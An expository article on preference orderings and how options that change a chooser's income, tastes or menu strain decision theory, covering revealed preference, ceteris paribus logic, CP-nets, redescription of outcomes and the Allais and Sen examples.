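# Preferences over options that change the chooser's own circumstances

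## What a preference ordering is, and how an option can change the person choosing

A preference ordering is a ranking of options by someone who may have to choose among them. Economists and decision theorists (who study how a rational agent chooses) mostly use a simple model in which a person ranks the options, constraints such as price or distance rule some out, and the person takes the highest-ranked option left. Economists use this model to predict what people will do. In welfare economics, which judges policies by how well people fare under them, they also use it to judge what would be good for people, usually by assuming that someone is better off with an option they rank higher.

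The ranking is normally assumed to be settled before the choice and unchanged by it. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook treatment of the economist's model, lists this among the assumptions that economists tend to leave implicit, and says it serves mainly to keep the theory usable, since changing one's preferences is not irrational. The assumption is harmless when someone chooses between a pear and an apple, but less obviously so when someone emigrates, has a child or retrains for another trade, because the option changes the income, prospects or tastes of the person whose ranking was supposed to decide the choice.

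### Rankings and the numbers that stand for them

The basic notion is weak preference. A person weakly prefers x to y, written x ≽ y, when she ranks x at least as high as y. She strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. She is indifferent between them, written x ∼ y, when both hold. Weak preference amounts to a preference ordering if it meets two conditions:

- Completeness: for any options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
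- Transitivity: for any options x, y and z, if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

People often have gaps in their rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sorts these gaps by whether and how the person could fill them. Sometimes a little reflection or information would leave only one way to fill the gap. Sometimes the person could fill it in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. And sometimes she cannot fill it at all, for example when she tries to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A gap differs from indifference in how a person responds to a small improvement. If she is indifferent between two jobs, she will take whichever offers an extra ten pounds, but if she cannot compare them, the extra money may not help her choose.

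Transitivity fails in ordinary cases too. If each of a thousand cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the one before, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. A drinker may well be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she clearly prefers the first to the last. Many theorists reply that transitivity is a standard for rational preference, not a description of people's actual preferences, so violations don't count against it, just as mistakes in arithmetic don't count against the rules of addition.

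When a preference ordering is complete and transitive, numbers can represent it. Suppose Jill writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. Completeness ensures that every option has a row, and transitivity ensures that none needs two. She can then number the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers. These numbers form a utility function u, where u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. Infinite sets need a further condition, continuity. For example, a buyer might rank cars by fuel efficiency and use acceleration only to break ties. This ordering is complete and transitive, but if both features vary continuously, no assignment of numbers reproduces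 it.

Utility in this sense is only a place in a ranking. Economists once thought of it as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto, writing in the 1900s, argued that since nobody could measure pleasure accurately, social scientists should keep to comparisons of better and worse. So if one person's best option has utility 10 and another's has utility 3, we can't tell from those numbers which of them is better served. The same is true of two rankings that one person makes at different times in her life.

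If a person ranks gambles as well as certainties, and her ranking of gambles meets some extra conditions, we can build a finer scale on which a gamble's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A gamble that yields K with probability p and L otherwise then has utility pU(K) + (1 − p)U(L). For example, if bread has utility 1, an apple has utility 0, and Marianne is indifferent between a pineapple for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of bread and a 30 per cent chance of an apple, then the pineapple has utility 0.7. Differences on this scale can be compared, as differences in temperature can. But the zero and the unit are still arbitrary, so two scales drawn up separately are no easier to compare than before.

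### A state of mind or a summary of choices

A person's preference ranking can be understood in two ways. On the mentalist reading, a preference is a judgement or attitude that combines with beliefs to cause choices. On the behavioural reading, it is a summary of the choices themselves, so "she prefers tea" describes a pattern in what she picks. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism and compare preferences to electrons, which physicists have good reason to think are real even though nobody sees them directly.

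The behavioural reading goes back to the American economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice and so rid economics of talk about mental states. His proposal grew into the method of revealed preference, which infers a preference ordering from observed choices. The method rests on a theorem. Let x R y mean that a person chooses x from some set of options that also contains y. (She may "choose" more than one option from a set if she is content with any of them.) The theorem is that R is a preference ordering if her choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if she ever chooses x when y is available, then whenever both are available and she chooses y, she also chooses x. R is complete because, offered just x and y, she must choose at least one. To see that R is transitive, suppose that x R y and y R z, and that she is offered all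 three options. If she chooses z, then by the axiom she also chooses y, and if she chooses y, she also chooses x. She therefore chooses x in every case, so x R z.

The theorem requires a person's choices from every pair and every trio of options, and her way of choosing must not change throughout. Critics add that even then the relation R need not be her preference. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, although he would much rather elope with her and in fact could. An observer who knows what Romeo does but not what he believes will get his preferences badly wrong. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy cares very much whether Elizabeth accepts his proposal, but accepting is up to her. One can try to repair the definition by asking what a person *would* choose if the choice were hers. However, *Rationality, Preferences,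 and Utility Theory* points out that hypothetical choices are no more observable than states of mind, and the reason for defining preference by choice was to avoid the unobservable.

The dispute between the mentalist and behavioural views continues. Thoma (2021), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, grants that economists need some account of how the chooser sees her options, but argues that preferences themselves can still be patterns of behaviour. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, answers Thoma and other critics and defends the mentalist view. On that view, a preference reflects everything the chooser thinks relevant, including duty. If Bonnie would enjoy an evening out but stays in because she promised to babysit, she prefers, in the economist's sense, to stay in. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* denies that there is a sharp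 line between the two views. They also differ on who can have preferences. A mentalist may deny that machines and institutions have them, while on the behavioural view they do if their choices are consistent enough.

When someone's choices are perfectly consistent and involve no risk, exactly one ordering fits them, and Dietrich and List accept that the remaining disagreement over the nature of the ordering is mainly metaphysical. The disagreement matters in practice when choices do not meet these conditions. Dietrich and List discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple politely takes the medium one, but takes the small one when the large one is missing. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices. The two choices do not show whether the guest is ranking each apple together with the impression that taking it makes,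 or following a rule of manners that is not part of any ranking.

### Ana and the village

Ana rents a flat near a tram stop in a city and goes to a concert most weeks. She is thinking of moving to a village. The move would affect her in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse but raise problems for different parts of the theory.

The most obvious change is to her income and surroundings. She would earn less, have a garden and live nine kilometres from the nearest shop. Even if her tastes stay exactly the same, her ranking of particular goods may change, because a car that is a nuisance in the city is close to a necessity in the village. In both places she wants to get her shopping home without much bother. If the objects of preference, the things she ranks, are "a car" and "no car", she appears to contradict herself when she moves. The contradiction disappears if they are "a car in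 the village" and "a car in the city", but then her surroundings are part of what she ranks, when before they looked like only a cause of her preference.

The move would also change which options Ana has later. Once she gives up her flat, city rents may rise beyond what she can afford, while in the village she might be able to keep a horse. The standard picture treats these as changes in her constraints, not her preferences. A shopper who likes bread best but buys a banana because the bread has sold out still likes bread best. So an observer who sees that Ana never goes to concerts after moving to the village learns very little about whether she would like to. The decision is also difficult for Ana herself, because she has to rank many possible futures, each with further choices that she will make in circumstances shaped by her earlier ones.

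The move may also change Ana's tastes. After three years of quiet she may find concerts tiresome and city streets unbearable. If she merely learns that the cottage is damp and no longer wants to live there, she still wants a dry house and knows more about where to get one. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, distinguish such cases from fundamental change, in which what a person wants shifts without her having learned anything about how to get what she already wanted. The social theorist Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, describes a farm labourer who makes the opposite move, to the city, and comes to prefer the mechanised kinds of farming that he used to rank at the bottom. Less conjecturally, Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, report that the design of a city affects which means of transport people prefer later on, even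 after they move. If Ana's tastes change in the same way, she will have one ranking before the move and another after it, and consulting one rather than the other requires a reason.

In practice the three effects overlap. Elster's title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, and his theme is that a shortage of options can itself change what people want. A change in what Ana can have can therefore change what she likes. The effects can also look identical from outside. If Ana took the tram in the city and drives in the village, the distances may be longer, there may be no tram, or she may have come to enjoy driving. To tell these apart, an observer would have to see what she did if a tram line opened in the village or if she moved back to her old flat, and observers rarely get that chance.

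### The question, and three answers to it

We can simplify Ana's options to four lives: a flat or a house in the city, and a cottage or a farm in the village. In the city she ranks the flat above the house, and in the village she ranks the cottage above the farm. Leaving ties aside, six orderings of the four lives agree with both rankings, including one that puts both village lives on top and one that puts both city lives on top. If she now gives up the flat for the cottage, with a clear idea of what to expect, she must rank the cottage above the flat, which leaves three orderings. These place the farm above the flat, between the flat and the house, or below both.

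That calculation assumes that there is one ordering and that it belongs to a single Ana. Neither is certain, which raises three questions. Does one ordering cover both Ana in the city and Ana in the village? If so, is it the ordering she has now, the one she would have after the move, or one that she keeps throughout? Could anyone, including Ana, learn it from what she does?

One answer is yes, if each option is described fully enough. The economist Kenneth Arrow required this description to include "everything that matters to the agent". On this view, the description covers Ana's income, prospects and tastes as well as the cottage.

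Another answer is that a ranking makes sense only while the circumstances stay fixed. Elster comes close to this when he asks whether the Industrial Revolution was good for people whose wants it changed. Suppose they preferred the old way of life before the Revolution and the new one after it. Elster writes that "no more can be said" by anyone who has only rankings to go on.

Another possible answer is that Ana does have a single ordering, but we can't identify it from her choices alone. When rival explanations fit the same behaviour, Dietrich and List recommend looking for more evidence, such as new choice situations, what people say about their reasons, and psychological data. Anyone who takes the behavioural reading strictly can't give this answer, because on that reading there is nothing more to learn about Ana's preferences once we know all her choices.

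## What "other things being equal" means in a preference

Many everyday statements of preference already hold the chooser's circumstances fixed, so even someone who thinks rankings make sense only when those circumstances are fixed can accept them. In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences* (2009), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson recalls telling his wife that a round table was better for their living room than a square one. He meant that a round table beats any square table of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that every round table beats every square one whatever they cost. This is a ceteris paribus preference, a preference for one thing over another when everything else is equal.

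General rules of preference need a clause like "other things being equal". Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, give an example about jobs. Suppose that every well-paid job is at least as good as every badly paid one, and that every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours. The first rule makes a well-paid job with long hours at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours, while the second makes the badly paid job at least as good as the well-paid one. Anyone who accepts both rules must therefore consider the two jobs exactly equal. This absurd result disappears if each rule covers only jobs that match in other respects, but then the rules don't rank these two jobs, because they differ in both pay and hours.

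### What the clause holds equal

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright built the clause "other things being equal" into his book *The Logic of Preference* (1963). He explained preferences between states of affairs that can hold together, such as having a raincoat and having an umbrella, in terms of changes. Suppose someone prefers the raincoat. If she had both, she would rather lose the umbrella, and if she had neither, she would rather gain the raincoat. If she had only the raincoat, she would keep it, and if she had only the umbrella, she would swap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) points out that every possible situation falls under one of these four cases. In each case she compares the same two outcomes, a raincoat without an umbrella and an umbrella without a raincoat. Von Wright therefore assumed that her starting point makes no difference,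 an assumption that later experiments on ownership call into question.

The clause itself appears in his logic as a principle that logicians call amplification. Let p and q be the two states, and let r be any other state of affairs. Then a person prefers p to q if and only if she

- prefers p-and-r to q-and-r, and
- prefers p-and-not-r to q-and-not-r.

Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, give the example of a walker who prefers her raincoat to her umbrella, other things being equal. She must prefer the raincoat both when she has her boots and when she doesn't. She may still prefer an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without them, because those options also differ in whether she has boots.

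Von Wright (1972), in *The logic of preference reconsidered*, restated the idea using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A person prefers p to q ceteris paribus if she prefers any world with p and not q to the otherwise identical world with q and not p. Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor (2020), in *A Ceteris Paribus Deontic Logic*, quote his explanation that these worlds cover only the person's "preference horizon", the circumstances she takes into account in the comparison, rather than every fact. Von Wright also warned that ceteris paribus preferences do not rank all states of affairs in a single order. If the walker preferred the raincoat when she had boots and the umbrella when she did not, she would have no ceteris paribus preference between the raincoat and the umbrella, although she could still rank all the worlds.

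Hansson's *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) relaxes the requirement of an exact match. It replaces complete worlds with alternatives that settle only the questions that arise in a given context. For the living room, these would be about height, wood and price. A rule that Hansson calls a representation function picks out the pairs of alternatives that are relevant to the comparison. The round table is then at least as good as the square one if it is at least as good in every relevant pair. The rule can select pairs by their similarity, which suits real tables, since no two have exactly the same finish. However, someone has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore.

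Van Benthem and colleagues instead include the list of fixed things, which they call Γ (gamma), in the statement of preference. We may compare two worlds only if each sentence in Γ is either true in both or false in both. This divides the worlds into groups and allows comparisons only within a group, an idea they take from Doyle and Wellman. If Γ contains just "I have my boots", there are two groups, one of worlds where I have my boots and one of worlds where I don't. Game theorists use the same method to define a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing her own move while the other players' moves stay fixed.

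An explicit list helps to explain why ceteris paribus preferences sometimes fail to be transitive. Van Benthem and colleagues show that this can happen when the list changes from one comparison to the next. Suppose Ana prefers a garden to a study and a study to a balcony, other things being equal, and that no home on the market has a study but neither of the other two. When we compare a garden with a study, we hold the balcony fixed, and only homes with a balcony can be matched. When we compare a study with a balcony, we hold the garden fixed, and only homes with a garden can be matched. Ana can therefore hold both preferences and still rank a home with just a balcony above a home with just a garden. If she does, she has no ceteris paribus preference for a garden over a balcony. If there were also a home with just a study, she would have to rank it below the one with just a garden and above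 the one with just a balcony, and so rank the garden home above the balcony home.

### Equal or normal

"Ceteris paribus" can also mean "other things being normal". Van Benthem and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine to white unless she is eating fish. "She prefers red" is true of normal meals, with fish as an exception, but false if it means she prefers red whenever the rest of the meal is the same, because she prefers white when both meals include fish. The "equal" reading roughly combines two claims of the "normal" kind, one about meals without fish and one about meals with it.

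The difference between the two readings matters when a person's circumstances change. Ana finds a car a nuisance in the city but would want one in the village. On the normal reading, "Ana prefers not to have a car" is true while city life is normal for her. After some years in the village it is false, even if she still ranks all fully described options as she did before. On the equal reading it was false all along, because her preference about cars always depended on where she lived. So someone who hears Ana say she would rather not have a car needs to know which reading she intends before concluding anything about what she would want in the village.

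### Preferential independence and CP-nets

The equal reading has a close counterpart in decision theory. Write each option as a pair (x, z), where x is the feature of interest and z is everything else. The feature is preferentially independent of everything else if, for any two of its values x and y,

(x, z) ≽ (y, z) for one z only if (x, z′) ≽ (y, z′) for every z′.

So if Ana's ranking of cars were preferentially independent of place, we could find out what she prefers in the city and apply it to the village. Doyle and Wellman note that their ceteris paribus clause is slightly looser than this condition. Their clause allows Ana to strictly prefer quiet evenings when she is in the city but be indifferent about them when she is in the village. Preferential independence excludes that, because indifference at one z implies indifference at every z.

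Anyone who values an option by adding up separate scores for its features assumes preferential independence. If the utility of (x, z) is u(x) + v(z), then v(z) cancels when we compare (x, z) with (y, z). But one feature can be preferentially independent of another without the reverse being true. A person might prefer quiet evenings to busy ones in both the village and the city, yet prefer the village if her evenings are quiet and the city if they are busy. Her ranking of evenings is then independent of place, but her ranking of places depends on her evenings.

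Computer scientists record such dependences in a conditional preference network, or CP-net. This diagram has a node for each feature and an arrow from one feature to another when the ranking of the second feature's values depends on the value of the first. Each node has a table that ranks its feature's values, with a separate line for each combination of values of the features that point to it. Suppose Ana prefers the city to the village and quiet evenings to busy ones, other things being equal. Her CP-net has a single arrow, from place to car, and the following tables.

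| Feature | Depends on | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Place | nothing | city ≻ village |
| Evenings | nothing | quiet ≻ busy |
| Car | place | in the city, no car ≻ car; in the village, car ≻ no car |

The tables save a lot of writing. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible outcomes, but twenty lines are enough for the tables if no feature depends on more than one other.

To compare two outcomes, we look for a chain that leads from one to the other by changing a single feature at a time, with every change an improvement according to the tables. If we hold Ana's evenings fixed, such a chain ranks all four combinations of place and car:

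(city, no car) ≻ (city, car) ≻ (village, car) ≻ (village, no car).

The failure of independence therefore leaves no options unranked here. Options do go unranked when two features don't depend on each other. No chain of improvements leads from (quiet, village) to (busy, city), because Ana would have to give up quiet, and none leads back, because she would have to give up the city. Dubois, Prade and Touazi explain in *Conditional Preference Nets and Possibilistic Logic* that a CP-net in general yields only a partial ordering.

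### Why a preference for quiet does not decide Ana's move

Unfortunately, the gap falls exactly where Ana has to choose. Suppose that her flat is on a noisy street and her friends call round most nights, so that if she stays her evenings will be busy, and if she moves they will be quiet. Her options are (quiet, village) and (busy, city). She prefers quiet evenings to busy ones in either place, which might seem to favour moving. But here are two complete orderings of the four pairs:

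- Ordering A: (quiet, city) ≻ (quiet, village) ≻ (busy, city) ≻ (busy, village)
- Ordering B: (quiet, city) ≻ (busy, city) ≻ (quiet, village) ≻ (busy, village)

Both orderings rank quiet above busy in both the city and the village, and both rank the city above the village when Ana's evenings are the same. They differ only over whether quiet or the city matters more. Ana will move if she has ordering A and stay if she has ordering B. If quiet adds 3 points to a life and the city adds 2, we get ordering A, and if we swap the points we get ordering B.

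Taken alone, her preference for quiet leaves six orderings without ties, just as her rankings of homes did, and she moves in five of them. We can't conclude that she will probably move, since we have no reason to think the six are equally probable. If we add that she prefers the city to the village, other things being equal, only A and B are left.

Inferring the ceteris paribus preference from the choice is just as hard. If Ana moves, we learn that she ranks (quiet, village) above (busy, city). But she might prefer busy evenings in both places and put up with the quiet because she badly wants a garden. To find out, we would have to offer her both kinds of evening in the same place. But to predict the move, we need to know how she trades quiet against the city, which we can't learn from any number of comparisons within one place.

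### Options that bring the change with them

Ana could live on a quiet street in the city or above a noisy pub in the village, so her preference for quiet compares lives she might lead. Marriage and parenthood are harder to separate from the rest of a life. A parent cannot have a child and keep her free time, spending, sleep and friendships all as they were, and what she cares about usually changes too. Some links hold by definition, since nobody can be married without a spouse. If all such things must be equal, no life with a child matches any life without one, and we have nothing to compare.

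Doyle and Wellman's formal definitions let us restrict comparisons to cases that could actually exist, and they prove that a comparison becomes trivial if the restriction rules out every case on one side. It also becomes trivial in this situation, where cases exist on both sides but none of them match. On their definition, p is at least as good as q if p does at least as well in every matching pair. When there are no matching pairs, this is automatically true, and so is the reverse, so parenthood and childlessness each come out at least as good as the other. Every possible ordering of the real lives satisfies both statements, including one that puts all the lives with children at the top, so the statements don't show indifference.

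Von Wright avoided the problem by assuming that his elementary states were independent, so that every combination was possible. In his logic, a state counts as one of the "other things" if it has a different letter from the states under comparison. But different letters can stand for linked facts. If p is "Ana is married" and r is "Ana has a spouse", amplification requires us to rank p-and-not-r, a combination that can't occur. Doyle and Wellman complain that von Wright never dealt with the difficulties of defining "all else" by symbols alone.

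Hansson's similarity rule looks more promising, since it does not require an exact match. We could compare a life with a child to the most similar life without one. But suppose Ana now has twenty free hours a week and a salary of £30,000. As a parent, she might keep the salary and have five free hours, or keep the hours and earn half as much. Which is closer to her present life depends on how much weight we give to time and to money. She might well prefer the first to her present life, and her present life to the second. The weights would then determine whether she prefers having a child, ceteris paribus. We could instead let everything vary that a child would in fact change. But then we are comparing her whole life as a parent with her whole life without children, and the ceteris paribus clause no longer restricts the comparison.

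A defender of the clause might reply that the matching life need only be imaginable. Ana can imagine having a child while her evenings, income and friendships stay as they are, and ask herself whether she would like that. Leonard Savage's theory of decision under uncertainty also needs rankings of acts that nobody could perform. Doyle and Wellman give an example in which an imaginary case can help. It has five kinds of people: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. Assume that taller is better and that thinner is better, other things being equal. These rules do not rank the short, fat person against anyone, because nobody else has the same height or the same weight. Suppose we add a fictitious person who is short and trim. The tall, trim person ranks above the fictitious one, who ranks above the short, fat one, so by transitivity the tall, trim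 person ranks above the short, fat one, and both of them are real.

This works because both differences favor the same option. In hard choices they usually don't. Suppose Ana would like a child if her evenings would be free either way, and also if they would be full either way. She also prefers free evenings to full ones, with or without a child. The lives open to her are (child, full evenings) and (no child, free evenings). Of the two imaginary lives, (child, free evenings) is better than both real ones, and (no child, full evenings) is worse than both. Neither falls between the real lives in her preferences, so neither can be used to rank them. She is in the same position as she was over the village, and imagining more matched pairs won't help. An imaginary case would help if having a child brought a change she wanted anyway, such as seeing more of her sister, but then she would have had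 little trouble deciding.

It is also doubtful that the imagined life contains what she wants. If part of the appeal of having a child is spending her evenings with it, then having a child who takes up none of her evenings lacks part of that appeal. And if parenthood would change how much she values a free evening, then keeping her tastes the same means imagining a parent with the tastes of a childless person. Ana may be able to rank that life, but she will not lead it, so she needs to compare the two lives she could lead, each with the evenings, income and tastes that come with it.

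## Writing the chooser's circumstances into the options

Many economists and philosophers would say that Ana should have been comparing whole lives all along. On their view, if her ranking seems to shift with her circumstances, someone has described her options too briefly. Their argument has three premises:

1. What a person ranks are outcomes, and a full description of an outcome mentions everything about it that matters to her, including her own circumstances.
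2. She can compare any two outcomes described in this way, and her comparisons are transitive.
3. If she seems to rank the same things differently in different circumstances, the descriptions left something out, and she was really ranking different things.

If all this is right, Ana ranks outcomes the same way in the city and in the village, though moving changes which outcomes she can still reach.

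Writing circumstances into the options often matches how people explain their choices. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, mention a diner who orders cold salad in hot weather and hot soup in cold weather. She ranks soup on a cold day above salad on a cold day, and salad on a hot day above soup on a hot day, and she can hold both preferences all year round. The repair also lets Ana rank a life with a child, including everything the child would change, against her life without one, which the ceteris paribus clause could not do. It adds little complication when circumstances don't matter. If Ana doesn't care whether she eats an apple on a Monday or a Tuesday, she is indifferent between the two outcomes, and we can ignore the day.

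The second premise is a large assumption, since it covers every pair of lives that Ana might lead, including lives in which she has different tastes. But most of the dispute has been about the third premise, because a theorist can use it to explain away any inconsistency.

### Choices that depend on what else is on offer

The menu, or set of options on offer, is one of the chooser's circumstances. A choice is menu-dependent when a person's ranking of two options varies with what else is on the menu. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest at a party takes a pear from a tray holding several pears and one apple. He would have taken an apple if there had been two. He likes apples better but thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind.

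The guest's choices break a very weak rule of consistency called Chernoff's condition. Under this condition, someone who picks x from a menu and turns down y will not pick y from any larger menu that still includes x. The guest picks a pear over an apple, but then picks an apple when the only change is an extra apple.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues show how to restore consistency. For each fruit, we ask whether taking it from one tray differs, in any way that bears on the guest's manners, from taking it from another. If it does, we count the two as different options. That gives us three options here: the last apple, an apple with another left on the tray, and a pear with others left. Now suppose the guest has this ordering:

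apple with another left ≻ pear with others left ≻ last apple.

When the tray has one apple, he can take the last apple or a pear, and he takes the pear. When it has two, he can take an apple and leave one behind, and he does. One ordering produces both choices. It also predicts, for example, that he will take an apple from a tray with three apples and several pears.

In another of Sen's examples, the menu matters because it carries information. An acquaintance invites a woman to tea, and she accepts. If he had offered her tea or cocaine, she would have gone home because of what she had learned about him. She could describe her worry, having tea in a house where people take cocaine, without mentioning the menu. The guest with the fruit could not explain his manners without mentioning it, because "the last apple" refers to what else is on the tray.

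The economist Walter Bossert treats the tea example as a choice under uncertainty. When the host mentions only tea, accepting might lead to tea in a house with cocaine or tea in a house without it. When he also mentions cocaine, only the first is possible. The woman may prefer the uncertain visit to going home, but prefer going home to visiting a house she knows has cocaine. Her ranking of the possible evenings stays the same, but she has learned more about which one she would get, as Ana does when she finds out the cottage is damp.

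### If every difference counts

Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not settle how finely to divide the options. If we never distinguish between taking a fruit from one tray and taking it from another, the guest is inconsistent, as under the original theory. At the other extreme, we could treat an option as new whenever the menu changes, so that "an apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears" differs from "an apple from a tray with one apple and nine pears".

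No choice can then be inconsistent with any other. We can give a score of 1 to every option a person picks and 0 to every option she turns down. Since each option belongs to just one menu, no option gets both scores. On every menu she picks exactly the options with the highest score, so her choices fit an ordering. The same construction works for someone who chooses by rolling dice.

The triviality objection is that if outcomes can be redescribed without limits, no behaviour could conflict with the axioms, so we can't test them and they can't help anyone decide what to do. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who warned in 1975 that without such limits "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". If we could redescribe Ana's options freely, we could find an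 ordering to fit any set of moves between city and village, but it would not help us predict her next move.

We also cannot decide how finely to divide the options by looking at the choices alone. We could separate the last apple from other apples only because we knew something about table manners. Sen (1993) discussed such cases in *Internal Consistency of Choice* and concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue convincingly that models with redescribed options, which some theorists took as an answer to Sen, support him, since nobody can build one without knowing what the chooser cares about.

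They also conclude that when a person's choices break a rule of consistency, either she is inconsistent or the observer has left something she cares about out of the options. The observer can't tell which from her choices alone. However careful he has been, he may have missed one of her concerns, so he can say only that she is inconsistent if his list of them is complete.

### Broome's requirements of indifference

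The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences run in a circle, so they are not transitive. Maurice replies that staying at home is not always the same thing. If he turns down the mountains to stay at home he looks like a coward, and if he turns down Rome he doesn't. With the two kinds of staying at home written out separately, his preferences form a line:

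home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering.

Under Broome's rule, two outcomes are different if some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise they count as the same outcome, and rationality requires indifference between them. Maurice's defence therefore works only if it is reasonable to care about looking cowardly. The rule lets Ana treat having a car in a village without shops and having one in a city with trams as different outcomes, because it is reasonable to want a car more in the village. It would not let her rank cars differently on odd and even days of the month.

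Broome thought that the rule refuted moderate Humeanism, a popular view named after David Hume, on which any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. If coherence has no content until we know which preferences are reasonable, then rationality must require more than coherence. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the Humean by arguing that standard decision theory assumes a description that captures whatever is relevant to the agent, and does not address whether that description is legitimate. That may save moderate Humeanism, but it leaves the observer without a way to find the right description.

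Baccelli and Mongin complain that "rational" is ambiguous in Broome's rule. If it means only that the preference would make the person's choices coherent, the rule excludes very little. If it means the preference is justified, we have to decide whether politeness was called for at the party, and perhaps whether good manners are worth having, before we can say whether Sen's guest is consistent.

The main objection, due to the philosopher James Dreier, is that the rule depends on the preferences a person could reasonably have, not the ones she has. Suppose Maurice doesn't care what people think of him. A preference for not looking cowardly would still be reasonable, so the rule still treats staying at home as two different outcomes and doesn't count his preferences as inconsistent, even though they are circular. We could instead distinguish outcomes only when the person actually prefers one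 to the other, which Baccelli and Mongin think is the best of the proposed rules. But then we have to find out what she prefers, since a guest may know that taking the last apple is rude and not care.

We can't always find out what a person prefers by offering them a choice. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of going mountaineering, because the first requires a menu of home and Rome, and the second a menu of home and mountaineering. We could infer the preference from his other choices if we assumed that his preferences were transitive, but that is what we were trying to establish. Ana is easier to study because, while she is deciding where to live, she can choose between a car in the village and no car in the city.

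### Whether redescription saves the axioms

Baccelli and Mongin think that rules like Broome's do not address a further problem, which is that theorists seldom work out their redescriptions in full. Their main example is a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone draws a ball from an urn of a hundred numbered balls. The table shows what four gambles pay, in millions of francs.

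| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B, because A is certain, and D over C, because both are risky and D pays much more. These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two gambles should not depend on how much they pay in the cases where they pay the same. A and B pay the same on balls 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the first eleven balls, A matches C and B matches D. So under the principle, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

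The usual redescription adds the chooser's feelings to the outcome. If she takes B and draws ball 11, she gets nothing and bitterly regrets giving up a guaranteed fortune. If she takes D and draws ball 11, she would probably have got nothing anyway, so she feels little regret. "Nothing with regret" and "nothing without regret" are different outcomes, so B and D no longer match on ball 11 and the principle doesn't apply. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa remarked that "no longer is zero the same as zero" was a drawback of this move, which he described without endorsing.

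Baccelli and Mongin point out that a regretful person who takes A and draws one of the first ten balls will also regret missing 500 million. Suppose she picks whichever gamble has the smaller worst regret. This is u(500) − u(100) for A and u(100) − u(0) for B. C has the same worst regret as A, and D the same as B, because regret depends on the difference between what two gambles pay on the same ball. So she prefers A to B only if she prefers C to D, and Allais's choices remain unexplained.

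Disappointment explains the choices better. A person feels it when she gets less than the gamble she chose led her to expect. B pays 139 million on average and D pays 50 million, so getting nothing is more disappointing with B, and a theory that subtracts something for disappointment can account for both of Allais's choices. But the value of getting nothing on ball 11 then depends on what the other balls would have paid, which the sure-thing principle was supposed to rule out. So neither feeling, properly worked out, both explains the choices and saves the principle.

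They are a little less critical of the redescription of Sen's examples. It preserves Chernoff's condition, but only because neither tray contains everything on the other once we have renamed the fruit, so the condition no longer applies to the guest's two choices. They want the condition to help explain what he does. This is a fair criticism, although we can still use the repaired ordering to predict what he will choose from other trays. Redescription works best for Ellsberg's paradox, which concerns bets on an urn whose contents are partly unknown, but the theorist then has to redescribe the states of nature as well as the outcomes.

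The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would rather keep the ordinary rule for gambles, let outcomes include whatever people care about, and restrict the utility function. A theory of regret would then specify how much regret lowers the value of each prize. In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) consider this hopelessly impractical for regret, and Schwarz concedes that they may be right.

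### Preferences that rest on properties

Another way to limit redescription is to describe options by the properties that move the person who chooses. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, suppose that at any time she attends to some set M of properties and ignores the rest. Write M(x) for the properties in M that option x has. Then

x ≽ y in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y),

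where ≥ is a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, which they call her weighing relation. For instance, someone may rank "sweet and healthy" above "healthy", "healthy" above "sweet", and "sweet" above having neither property. Offered a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet, she takes the healthy one if she has both properties in mind. If she is thinking only about sweetness, she takes the sweet one. Her ranking of cakes has changed, but her weighing relation has not.

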